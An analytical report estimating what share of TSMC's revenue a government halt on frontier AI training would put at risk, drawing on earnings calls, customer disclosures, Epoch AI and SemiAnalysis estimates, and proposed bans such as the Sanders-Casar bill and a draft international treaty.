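# How much TSMC revenue a halt to frontier AI training would put at risk

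## What TSMC sells and what a training halt would stop

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. It makes processors for Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Google, which own no factories that could make them, and sells none under its own name. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), so its sales now depend heavily on how much computing AI developers want to buy.

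Part of that computing goes into training frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. Some researchers and legislators want governments to stop this work because they fear it will produce systems that nobody can control. TSMC would lose some orders in a halt. The number would depend on what governments prohibited, what share of the chips' work is training, and who else would want the factories' output.

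### From wafer to server

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Over several months, machines use light to print circuit patterns onto the wafer and build up the circuits layer by layer. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. The main die of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, measures 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about sixty, some of which will be defective. The same wafer can hold several hundred phone processors of around 100 square millimetres each. Because the number of chips per wafer varies so much, foundries measure their capacity in wafers per month rather than in chips.

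A node is a generation of manufacturing process. The leading edge consists of TSMC's three newest node families, N5, N3 and N2, or 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, though the numbers no longer measure any real feature of the chip. Each new node packs in more transistors and uses less electricity per operation, but its wafers cost more. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue, N3 33% and N5 28%, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language transcript of TSMC's earnings call. Together, they accounted for 69%. TSMC's "advanced technologies" category also includes the older 7-nanometre node, which brought in another 10%.

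TSMC told investors on the same call that it was converting N5 equipment in Taiwan to make N3 wafers and shifting capacity among N7, N5 and N3. A production line that loses one customer can therefore often make something else, though the switch takes time and the new product may sell at a different price.

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom accelerators, which companies design for their own use. Most accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Companies such as SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply this memory. TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Other manufacturers mount the finished packages on boards and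 build the boards into servers, which cloud companies install in data centres.

TSMC earns money on the wafer and the packaging. The chip's designer, the memory makers and the server builders take the rest of what the final buyer pays. If a cloud company cancels a billion dollars of server orders, TSMC therefore loses much less than a billion in revenue.

### Training, research compute and inference

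An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pre-training builds the model's general abilities from a huge body of data. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance to follow instructions.

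Inference means running a trained model to serve users. The parameters stay fixed, and the computer only works out the answer.

Developers also need a great deal of computing besides inference for customers and the final training of a product. Research compute covers everything they use to make models: experiments, the generation of training data, and the final runs. The line between research compute and inference depends partly on purpose, because a model that writes practice problems for its successor runs with fixed parameters, just as it does for a paying customer.

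The same chip can usually do all of this work, because most of it is multiplying large tables of numbers. Training needs more memory and faster links between chips, since thousands of them must keep exchanging results, and some accelerators suit one job better than the other. But a cloud company can take a cluster that trained a model last month and use it to answer customers' questions this month. Anyone enforcing a training halt would have to account for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents a draft treaty on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants AI development halted. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell training from inference.

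For TSMC, this means that a ban on training would not make accelerators useless. It would remove one of the reasons to buy them.

### Three kinds of halt

A narrow halt bans training runs above a set amount of computation, while smaller runs and inference continue. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development based on such a limit. The most prominent current example in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks) and pause "advanced" AI. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders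 superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Ten thousand of them would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of that speed. The threshold limits the size of a single run and does not directly limit how many chips a company may own. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their plan, mentions export controls as a way to keep other countries from building superintelligence, but no limit on chip production.

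The effect of the pause would depend largely on how the new department interpreted "development". If the pause covered only runs above the threshold, developers could keep their chips busy with any number of smaller experiments. If it also covered experiments that prepare for a larger run, it would be a broad halt.

A broad halt bans all research compute for frontier models but lets inference continue. The training and research rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues come close to this. They prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval from inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. The ceiling is deliberately below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is over the draft's limit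 but under the American threshold. Further training of any model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so companies could keep serving their current models but could not substantially retrain them.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues justify this with an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would fit under their ceiling in about two years, and a cap on computation alone would soon stop very little. The agreement's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology, so some demand for training chips would survive even under this agreement.

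A halt with chip limits is a broad halt that also restricts the making or sale of AI chips. The draft agreement as a whole falls in this category because it regulates who may hold accelerators and where. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed that threshold, as would one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack. Members would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for approval. They would also control exports of AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. The draft's definition of this equipment includes tools for advanced packaging, which is a large part of TSMC's AI business.

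Under the draft, the coalition would track new chips as they are made, and its technical body would have a division for "Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards". Scher and colleagues also consider a harsher option, decommissioning existing chips and the supply chain that produces them. This would lengthen the time a country needed to break out of the agreement, perhaps to a decade or more. They prefer to let existing chips keep running under supervision.

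Only parties to the agreement could operate chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would find it hard to join a treaty led by the United States and China because of its diplomatic status. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a way around this problem. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Without a similar arrangement for chips, TSMC's legal position under the agreement would be unclear.

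Governments could also limit chip sales without regulating chips. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Training would remain legal, but buyers of accelerators would run short of places to put them, and TSMC could lose orders for inference chips as well as training chips.

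All three kinds of halt leave inference alone, but the Sanders-Casar bill might not. Besides imposing a pause, it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first characteristic on the list, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release had said that today's models can automate such research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Both statements can be true, since many AI systems have none of the listed characteristics. But the leading commercial models seem to have at least one, and a strict reading would take them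 off the market. That would be worse for TSMC than a halt to training alone, because inference, the most obvious other use for its accelerators, would shrink too. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI, which would mainly affect research compute.

The American pause would bind only developers in the United States, until a new department was ready, while the draft agreement is meant to cover every country and might last for decades. A chip buyer who expects a one-year pause may well keep ordering, but one who expects a twenty-year pause has little reason to.

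### The revenue at risk

Revenue at risk means the sales that TSMC would lose in a given period after other customers had taken up what they could of the freed capacity. It is the product of four factors:

revenue at risk = total revenue × AI-chip share × fraction of AI-chip orders lost × (1 − refill)

Total revenue is what TSMC would have sold in the period without a halt. The AI-chip share is the part of those sales from AI accelerators. The fraction of AI-chip orders lost is the part of accelerator orders, by value, that were for the halted work and would disappear with it. Refill is the part of that lost value that orders for other uses would replace.

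This sum must count inference orders only once. If a cloud company planned to buy accelerators for training and, after a halt, buys the same number for inference, the order counts as lost and then refilled. Refilled orders must be measured in dollars, not wafers, because a phone chip that replaces an accelerator may bring in less revenue per wafer and needs no CoWoS packaging.

Because the factors multiply, an error in any one of them throws the result off by the same proportion. The last factor is especially sensitive when other uses would replace most of the lost orders. If they replaced 90% of those orders instead of 80%, the revenue at risk would fall by half.

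The formula leaves out ordinary server processors and networking chips, which AI data centres also buy but TSMC does not count as accelerators. TSMC's management named both in October as growing sources of AI-related demand. A halt that slowed the building of data centres would reduce these sales too, so the formula somewhat understates the exposure.

Total revenue is the only one of the four factors that TSMC publishes. The company took in about $122 billion in 2025. In October 2026 it raised its growth forecast for the year to 44% in dollar terms (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), which implies sales of about $176 billion. The quarterly figures add up to about the same amount. TSMC (2026) reported $40.2 billion for the second quarter, 12% more than in the first, which implies about $35.9 billion for the first. Third-quarter revenue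 was $46.7 billion, and the company expected between $52.3 billion and $54.3 billion in the fourth. High-performance computing, a sales category that combines AI accelerators with PC and server processors and networking chips, made up 68% of third-quarter revenue, and smartphones made up 21%.

At the 2026 level, each percentage point of TSMC's revenue is worth nearly $1.8 billion a year. Revenue is also growing quickly. Four quarters at the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast would total about $213 billion, and at that level the same percentage loss would cost TSMC roughly three-quarters more in dollars than in 2025.

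## The share of TSMC's revenue that comes from AI chips

AI chips will probably account for between 20% and 40% of TSMC's revenue in 2026, and about a quarter fits the evidence best. This is an estimate because TSMC has not published the share for 2026. Its figure for high-performance computing (HPC) is too broad, since it includes chips for ordinary PCs and servers. Its figure for AI accelerators is close to the share used in the formula, but the latest one covers 2025, and 2026 sales will be more than 40% higher.

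### High-performance computing and AI accelerators

HPC brought in 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and smartphones 29% (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). HPC revenue grew by 48% that year and smartphone revenue by 11%. HPC's share rose to 61% in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), 66% in the second (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and 68% in the third. If it stays at 68% in the fourth quarter and sales match the midpoint of TSMC's forecast, HPC will bring in about $116 billion in 2026, up from $71 billion in 2025.

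| Period | Total revenue | HPC share | HPC revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $122bn | 58% | $71bn |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9bn | 61% | $21.9bn |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | 66% | $26.5bn |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | 68% | $31.8bn |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | $53.3bn | 68% (assumed) | $36.2bn |
| 2026 | $176bn | 66% | $116bn |

Smartphones lost share because HPC grew so fast. They still brought in nearly $10 billion in the third quarter (21% of revenue), slightly more than in an average quarter of 2025.

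C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors in January that AI accelerators had accounted for a "high-teens percent" of the company's total revenue in 2025, which could mean anything from about $21 billion (17%) to $23 billion (19%). At 18%, revenue from accelerators was $22 billion, less than a third of HPC revenue.

In April, Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, again defined the category as GPUs, custom accelerators and HBM controllers for training and inference in data centres. An HBM controller is the logic chip at the base of a stack of high-bandwidth memory. The category does not separate chips that train models from chips that serve users, and it excludes AI functions built into phone and PC processors.

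In January, TSMC raised its forecast for growth in AI accelerator revenue to a compound annual rate approaching the mid-to-high fifties in percent from 2024 to 2029. At 57% a year, this revenue would be about nine and a half times as large after five years. TSMC expected its total revenue to grow by nearly 25% a year over the same period, which would roughly triple it. Accelerators' share of the total would therefore also roughly triple.

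The forecast has risen since. In April Wei described the rate as "toward higher 50s". When an analyst asked for an update in July, Wei said growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" but gave no number because it kept rising. In October he said the actual rate "probably will be higher" than the January forecast, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

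### Estimating the 2026 share

The low end of the range uses the January forecast as given. If accelerator revenue grew by 57% from $22 billion, it would reach about $34.5 billion in 2026, or 20% of total revenue of $176 billion. Other readings of "high-teens" and "mid-to-high-fifties" would give a share between about 18% and 21%.

The high estimate assumes that accelerators account for all of the growth in HPC revenue, which is on course to rise by about $46 billion in 2026. Adding that to the $22 billion gives $68 billion, or 38% of the total. Accelerator revenue could be even higher if sales of other HPC chips fall.

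The high end would nearly double the revenue at risk compared with the low end. But both ends require something unlikely of the other HPC chips, which brought in about $49 billion in 2025:

| Growth in accelerator revenue, 2026 | Accelerator revenue | Share of TSMC's revenue | Implied growth in other HPC revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | $34.5bn | 20% | 68% |
| 100% | $44bn | 25% | 48% |
| 140% | $53bn | 30% | 30% |
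| 207% | $68bn | 38% | none |

At the low end, PC processors, server processors and network chips would together have grown faster than accelerators. Server processors did sell very well in 2026, but Wei said in April that high memory prices had softened the PC market. The January forecast is also out of date. TSMC then expected total revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026 and now expects 44%, a difference of about $17 billion. When asked in July what was driving the stronger outlook, Wei said, "It's all AI related, everything." If all the extra revenue came from accelerators, adding it to the low-end figure would put their share just under 30%. But "AI related" also covers other AI chips, so accelerators probably earned only part of the extra revenue.

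The high end would require accelerator revenue to triple in one year while other HPC revenue stayed flat, but TSMC reported strong demand for server processors throughout 2026. Packaging also limits growth. Analysts' benchmarks collected by the research group Epoch AI imply that average CoWoS capacity grew by about 60% between 2025 and 2026. Accelerator revenue can grow faster than that, because newer accelerators use more expensive wafers and other companies can do some of the packaging, but a tripling seems implausible.

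Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers more than doubled their spending on logic wafers and CoWoS packaging, from $7.1 billion in 2024 to $15.3 billion in 2025. If TSMC's accelerator revenue doubled again in 2026, it would reach $44 billion, or a quarter of total revenue. Other HPC revenue would then have grown by about half. A 30% share is also possible, but accelerator revenue would have to grow by 140%, far more than Wei has hinted at in public.

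### AI data-centre chips outside the accelerator category

The most important AI data-centre chips that TSMC leaves out of its accelerator figure are host processors, the ordinary central processing units (CPUs) that run a server's general software and supply the accelerators with data. In April an analyst asked whether TSMC would start including them. Wei said TSMC could not tell CPUs for AI servers from those for conventional servers, so it would leave them out for now and might reconsider later.

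This omission grew more important during 2026. TSMC attributed a "resurgence" of CPUs in AI data centres to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps instead of only answering questions. Between calls to the model, an agent may run programs or search files, mostly on CPUs. Wei said this demand was in addition to the demand for accelerators. Competition between CPU designs hardly affects TSMC, because it makes chips for almost all of the companies that design them.

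Some of this CPU demand comes from training. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of AI work raising the number of CPUs per GPU. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters according to the scores. CPUs often run the simulated environments and the checks that score the attempts. A broad halt would stop reinforcement learning on frontier models, and TSMC would lose CPU orders that its accelerator figure does not include.

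Network chips connect the accelerators to each other and the servers to the rest of the data centre. Nvidia's newest racks use an N3 host processor, the Vera, and N3 switch chips that link the GPUs. Chiam and colleagues report that the newest switches between racks, and the signal processors in their optical cables, are also moving to N3.

Even TSMC's oldest factories depend on AI to some extent. Wei said in July that power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them. TSMC makes these chips on decades-old processes such as 90 nanometres and 0.18 micrometres. Sensors that collect data for AI data centres to analyse were also scarce. Demand for most other chips on the older nodes was unremarkable.

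No published figure shows how much TSMC earns from the host processors and networking chips used in AI data centres. If accelerators are a quarter of TSMC's 2026 revenue, other HPC chips bring in about $72 billion. Each 10% of that $72 billion that depends on AI data centres adds four percentage points to TSMC's exposure. A halt to frontier training would not remove all of this revenue, because inference also needs these chips.

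### Revenue by node

TSMC also reports each node's share of its wafer revenue, which excludes packaging, testing and mask-making (masks are the templates for the circuit patterns). Wafer revenue was about $106 billion in 2025, or 87% of TSMC's total revenue, judging by the dollar figures for N3 and N5 that Epoch AI uses.

| Node family | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | – | – | 3% | 8% |
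| N3 | 24% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| N5 | 36% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| N7 | 14% | 13% | 11% | 10% |

Assuming wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N3 revenue grew by about 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while N5 revenue barely changed. During these months, TSMC was converting N5 equipment to N3, and AI chip designers were also moving to N3. But we can't calculate AI's share of revenue from the split by node, because TSMC uses each of its newest nodes to make chips for phones and PCs as well as data centres. Two research groups have tried to estimate AI's share.

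Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. They compared a model of AI chip production, broken down by chip family, with a model of TSMC's wafer output. Their definition of AI is broader than TSMC's because it includes host processors and network chips. Most of the rest of the 2026 output goes to phone chips and other CPUs.

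Much of this jump comes from AI chips changing nodes. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a process in the N5 family, and their successor, Rubin, uses N3. Google's and Amazon's newest accelerators also use N3. When a designer moves an AI chip from N5 to N3, AI's share of N3 rises even if TSMC sells no more AI chips. Phone makers are also moving to N2, partly because N3 is so scarce, which raises the 2027 figure further. AI's share of N3 will therefore rise faster than its share of TSMC's business.

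The 86% figure is also a forecast from March, and TSMC has raised its revenue forecast several times since then. N3 accounted for a third of wafer revenue in the third quarter, so 60% of N3 was worth only about a fifth of wafer revenue.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of the world's wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres in 2025, up from 7.1% in 2024. Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than the four combined.

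To estimate wafer supply, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each node by a typical wafer price, about $20,000 for N3 and $17,500 for N5. TSMC earned $8.0 billion from N3 in the fourth quarter of 2025, equivalent to 400,000 wafers. Dividing by TSMC's share of world capacity, about 90%, gives a global total of 445,000. Epoch AI checked its N3 figures against SemiAnalysis's, and its own were 4% to 13% higher, depending on the quarter.

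The demand side starts from estimates of how many chips each designer sold. Epoch AI moves these sales back by ten weeks, because a factory finishes a wafer well before the finished accelerator ships, and adds chips that were still in inventory or that export controls had made unsellable. It then converts chips into wafers:

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging)

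A wafer fits about 60 H100 dies. If 70% of them work and 97% of those survive packaging, one wafer yields about 41 chips, so a million H100s need fewer than 25,000 wafers. According to Epoch AI, the world produced about 3.8 million wafers at these nodes in 2025. Accelerators are large chips, but they sell in the millions, compared with hundreds of millions of phones.

In a separate estimate, Epoch AI put the same four designers' share of 2025 wafers at about 12%. The estimates differ mostly because this one assumes a 16-week lag between wafer and finished chip, so it compares the chips with an earlier period, when factories made fewer wafers. Both estimates imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers.

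Epoch AI's 10% and SemiAnalysis's 60% are therefore compatible. Epoch AI's figure covers N3 and N5 together in 2025, when most accelerators were still on N5, and includes only four companies' accelerators. SemiAnalysis's figure covers N3 alone in 2026 and also includes host processors, network chips and smaller designers' chips.

Packaging partly explains how AI chips could produce a high-teens share of TSMC's total revenue while using 10% of the newest wafers, from nodes that earned 60% of wafer revenue. Of the $15.3 billion that the four designers spent on wafers and packaging in 2025, Epoch AI assigns $7.0 billion to logic wafers and $8.3 billion to CoWoS packaging. If these estimates are right, TSMC earns more from packaging an accelerator than from making its processor.

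But $15.3 billion is only 12.5% of TSMC's 2025 revenue, well below the $22 billion that the company's own statement implies. The estimate is lower partly because Epoch AI does not track the accelerators of Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and several smaller designers, and its logic and packaging figures do not include HBM controllers as a separate purchase from TSMC. It also probably misses some Google and Amazon chips that were still in production. Prices may account for the rest of the gap, since Epoch AI applies one typical wafer price per node to all customers. TSMC's figure is the better guide to the total because the company knows what it sold, while Epoch AI's is more useful for the split between wafers and packaging.

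The node figures also allow a rough check on the 2026 share. If the fourth-quarter split matches the third quarter's, and wafers again earn 87% of total revenue, N3 will bring in about $47 billion in 2026. At SemiAnalysis's share of just under 60%, AI chips would account for $28 billion of that. TSMC was also still making Blackwell GPUs on N5, and SemiAnalysis expected them to outsell Rubin in 2026. With Epoch AI's 2025 figures standing in for these N5 wafers ($7.0 billion) and for packaging ($8.3 billion), the AI total is about $43 billion, again close to a quarter of TSMC's revenue.

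SemiAnalysis's 60% includes host processors and network chips, which biases this figure upward. But packaging volumes grew in 2026, and Epoch AI's 2025 spending total was lower than TSMC's own figure, both of which bias it downward. These errors partly cancel, but the true share could still be 20% or 30%.

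## The customers behind the AI orders

A few chip designers place most of TSMC's accelerator orders. They sell mainly to a few cloud companies, which run many of the chips for a few AI developers. A halt to frontier training would affect the developers first, and would affect TSMC once the cloud companies and chip designers had changed their plans.

### Nvidia and Apple

TSMC publishes its revenue from each customer that accounts for at least 10% of sales, without naming them. Its 2025 annual report lists two. Customer A accounted for NT$727 billion (about $23 billion), or 19% of revenue, up from 12% in 2024. Customer B accounted for NT$645 billion (about $21 billion), or 17%, down from 22%. Customer B's spending rose by 3% even though its share fell. Customer A's spending doubled, and that increase made up 41% of TSMC's revenue growth that year.

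Customer A is almost certainly Nvidia, and Customer B Apple. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies the larger one as Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on a podcast in January 2026 that his company was now TSMC's largest customer (eWeek, *Huang*, 2026). TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, would not confirm this, saying "We don't discuss that" (Culpium, *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*). In the same month, *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) still ranked Apple first, with about $24 billion, or 20% of TSMC's 2025 revenue. But TSMC's own figures, released in March, showed no customer at 20%. The customer closest to that share had doubled its spending in a year, which fits Nvidia's growth and not Apple's.

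The discussion of risks in TSMC's 2025 report also gives the combined share of the company's ten largest customers. The previous year's report includes figures back to 2022.

| Share of TSMC's revenue | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest customer | 23% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Second-largest customer | under 10% | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| Ten largest customers | 68% | 70% | 76% | 78% |

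TSMC's two largest customers together brought in 36% of revenue in both 2023 and 2025, but they were not the same two companies. According to TSMC's customer table for 2024, the second-largest customer in 2023 fell below 10% of revenue the next year, and the company that replaced it had been below 10% in 2023. If the replacement was Nvidia, its spending at TSMC more than tripled in two years.

Apple is a steadier customer than Nvidia. Its spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Kundojjala and colleagues describe this spending as the predictable baseline that justified the cost of new factories. TSMC knew Apple's orders about three years ahead, because a new iPhone comes out every year and sells in large numbers. Nvidia's orders depend on how quickly other companies build data centres.

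Nvidia's share has probably grown again in 2026. MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026) cites analysts' January estimates that Nvidia would bring TSMC about $33 billion in 2026 (22% of revenue) and Apple about $27 billion (18%). Those shares imply TSMC revenue of $150 billion. TSMC is now on course for about $176 billion, and most of the difference comes from AI, so the estimate for Nvidia looks too low. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. If its spending at TSMC also doubled in 2026, it would reach about $47 billion, or 27% of TSMC's revenue.

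Some of the money Nvidia pays TSMC is for chips other than AI accelerators. Nvidia spent $23 billion at TSMC in 2025, slightly more than TSMC's entire accelerator revenue of about $22 billion, which also included chips for Google, AMD and Amazon. Nvidia must therefore have spent several billion dollars on other products, such as graphics chips for gaming, host processors and network chips. We can't treat Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue as its share of the AI business.

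TSMC earned roughly ten cents for each dollar that Nvidia's customers spent. Nvidia paid TSMC about $5.8 billion in an average quarter of 2025, and its own revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was about $57 billion. At that rate, TSMC would lose about $1 billion in revenue if those customers cancelled $10 billion of Nvidia systems.

### Who uses each chip

Nvidia's GPUs have the widest range of users. Its data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Of that, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds (smaller companies that specialise in renting out accelerators), industrial firms and other enterprises.

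Demand from frontier developers accounts for a large part of both figures. OpenAI, for example, has relied mostly on Nvidia GPUs in data centres run by Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud CoreWeave. Meta uses GPUs for its language models, but also for the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. Cloud companies rent GPUs to thousands of other tenants, including banks, drug companies and software firms, most of which never train anything near the frontier. Nvidia does not publish a split by final use.

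No other accelerator designer accounted for as much as 10% of TSMC's 2025 revenue, or about $12 billion. The customers ranked third to tenth together accounted for 42%, an average of about $6 billion each, and some of them mainly design phone chips.

Broadcom probably has the largest AI business at TSMC after Nvidia. It turns Google's TPU design into a chip that a factory can make. Google uses TPUs to train and run its Gemini models, to run search and advertising, and to serve cloud customers. Chiam and colleagues expected a huge increase in TPU shipments in 2026, partly for Google itself and partly for outside buyers. The only outside buyer they name is Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Broadcom also sells the switch chips that connect racks of accelerators, whichever company designed them.

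Amazon designs its Trainium chips in-house, with help from outside firms that have included Marvell. The chips' most important user is again Anthropic, for which Amazon built a very large Trainium cluster, but other Amazon cloud customers use them too. TSMC was due to start making wafers for Trainium3 in early 2026 and to produce most of them in the second half of the year. A ban on Anthropic's research compute would therefore affect both Google's and Amazon's chip programmes at TSMC, even though the two companies are competitors.

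AMD's accelerators go mainly to large cloud companies and AI developers. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy several generations of them. But AMD also has TSMC make processors for PCs, ordinary servers and game consoles, so AI accounts for a much smaller share of its orders than of Nvidia's.

Meta's own accelerator, MTIA, began as a chip for recommendation systems, and Chiam and colleagues expect its volumes to be far lower than those of the other families. Recommendation systems are not frontier models in the usual sense, so demand for these chips should survive even a broad halt unless regulators defined the banned work very loosely.

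Marvell's and MediaTek's orders are harder to classify as AI or non-AI. Both companies help cloud companies design custom chips, and MediaTek has joined Google's TPU programme. But MediaTek's main business at TSMC is phone processors, and Marvell also sells many networking chips. Each accounted for less than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so TSMC discloses nothing about their orders.

The newest chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon use N3, as do Meta's MTIA and AMD's MI350. AMD's MI400 combines N2 compute dies with supporting dies on N3. If several designers cut their orders together, most of the wafers they gave up would be N3.

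### Who owns the accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI counts the chips each company has acquired since 2022 and converts them into H100-equivalents, using each chip's highest rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

That figure probably understates the five companies' importance to TSMC. The world total includes accelerators from Huawei, which is not a TSMC customer and sells mainly in China. The data also leave out custom chips from Meta and Microsoft. But rated speed only loosely indicates what a buyer paid, and 71% describes the stock of chips at the end of 2025 rather than the orders TSMC receives now.

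Newer orders seem somewhat more spread out among customers. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and enterprises rose by 195% in the year to October 2026, compared with 110% for its data-centre business as a whole. These growth rates imply that hyperscalers' purchases rose by about 71% and that their share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from 69% to 56%. Hyperscalers also buy nearly all of the TPUs and Trainium chips, so their share of all accelerator purchases is higher than 56%.

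Google and Meta train frontier models on their own hardware. Oracle mostly rents its hardware out, and OpenAI is by far its most prominent AI customer. Amazon and Microsoft do some of both. A company with a large advertising or cloud business can find other uses for idle accelerators more easily than one that built a data centre for a single AI developer.

### Why a long customer list may not help

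TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Having many customers normally makes a company safer, because one customer's good year can offset another's bad one. This protection is weaker the more closely the customers' orders move together.

Suppose that TSMC had N accelerator customers of equal size. Each one's orders vary from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and the orders of any two customers have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they move in step. The standard deviation of total orders, as a fraction of their average size, is then:

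σ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

If the orders are unrelated, going from two customers to ten cuts the variation from 0.71σ to 0.32σ. With a correlation of 0.8, the same change cuts it only from 0.95σ to 0.91σ, because whatever hurts one customer tends to hurt the rest.

A training halt would be close to the worst case because it would affect every frontier developer under the same law on the same day. If each buyer cancelled 30% of its accelerator orders, TSMC would lose 30% of its total accelerator orders, however many buyers it had. In practice the cuts would differ, since some buyers do more training than others and purchase commitments would delay some cancellations. Adding customers reduces the loss only if the new customers depend less on frontier training than the old ones.

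Having several chip designers as customers protects TSMC when they compete with each other. If Google's TPU takes business from Nvidia's GPUs, TSMC loses one order and gains another. Having several customers doesn't protect TSMC when total demand falls.

The customers are also mostly American, including Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and all five hyperscalers. Companies based in North America accounted for 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, but that figure includes Apple, so it isn't a measure of AI exposure. A pause that applied only in the United States would still reach most of the companies behind TSMC's accelerator orders.

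TSMC looks beyond its direct customers. C.C. Wei said in July 2026 that he believed each customer's forecast but not the sum of them, because "all the truth together is not a truth." Each chief executive plans aggressively, and they cannot all win the same business. TSMC therefore asks the cloud companies what they need and checks the progress of their data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. These checks help it avoid building too much for overconfident customers, but they would give little warning of a new law.

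### New customers

On the same call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked Wei about this risk, saying that TSMC's exposure to its top five customers seemed to be growing larger than at any point in its history. "No, that's not our concern," Wei replied. He said he was happy to see customers grow and denied that only the big ones were getting bigger, citing "a lot of new players in the AI industry."

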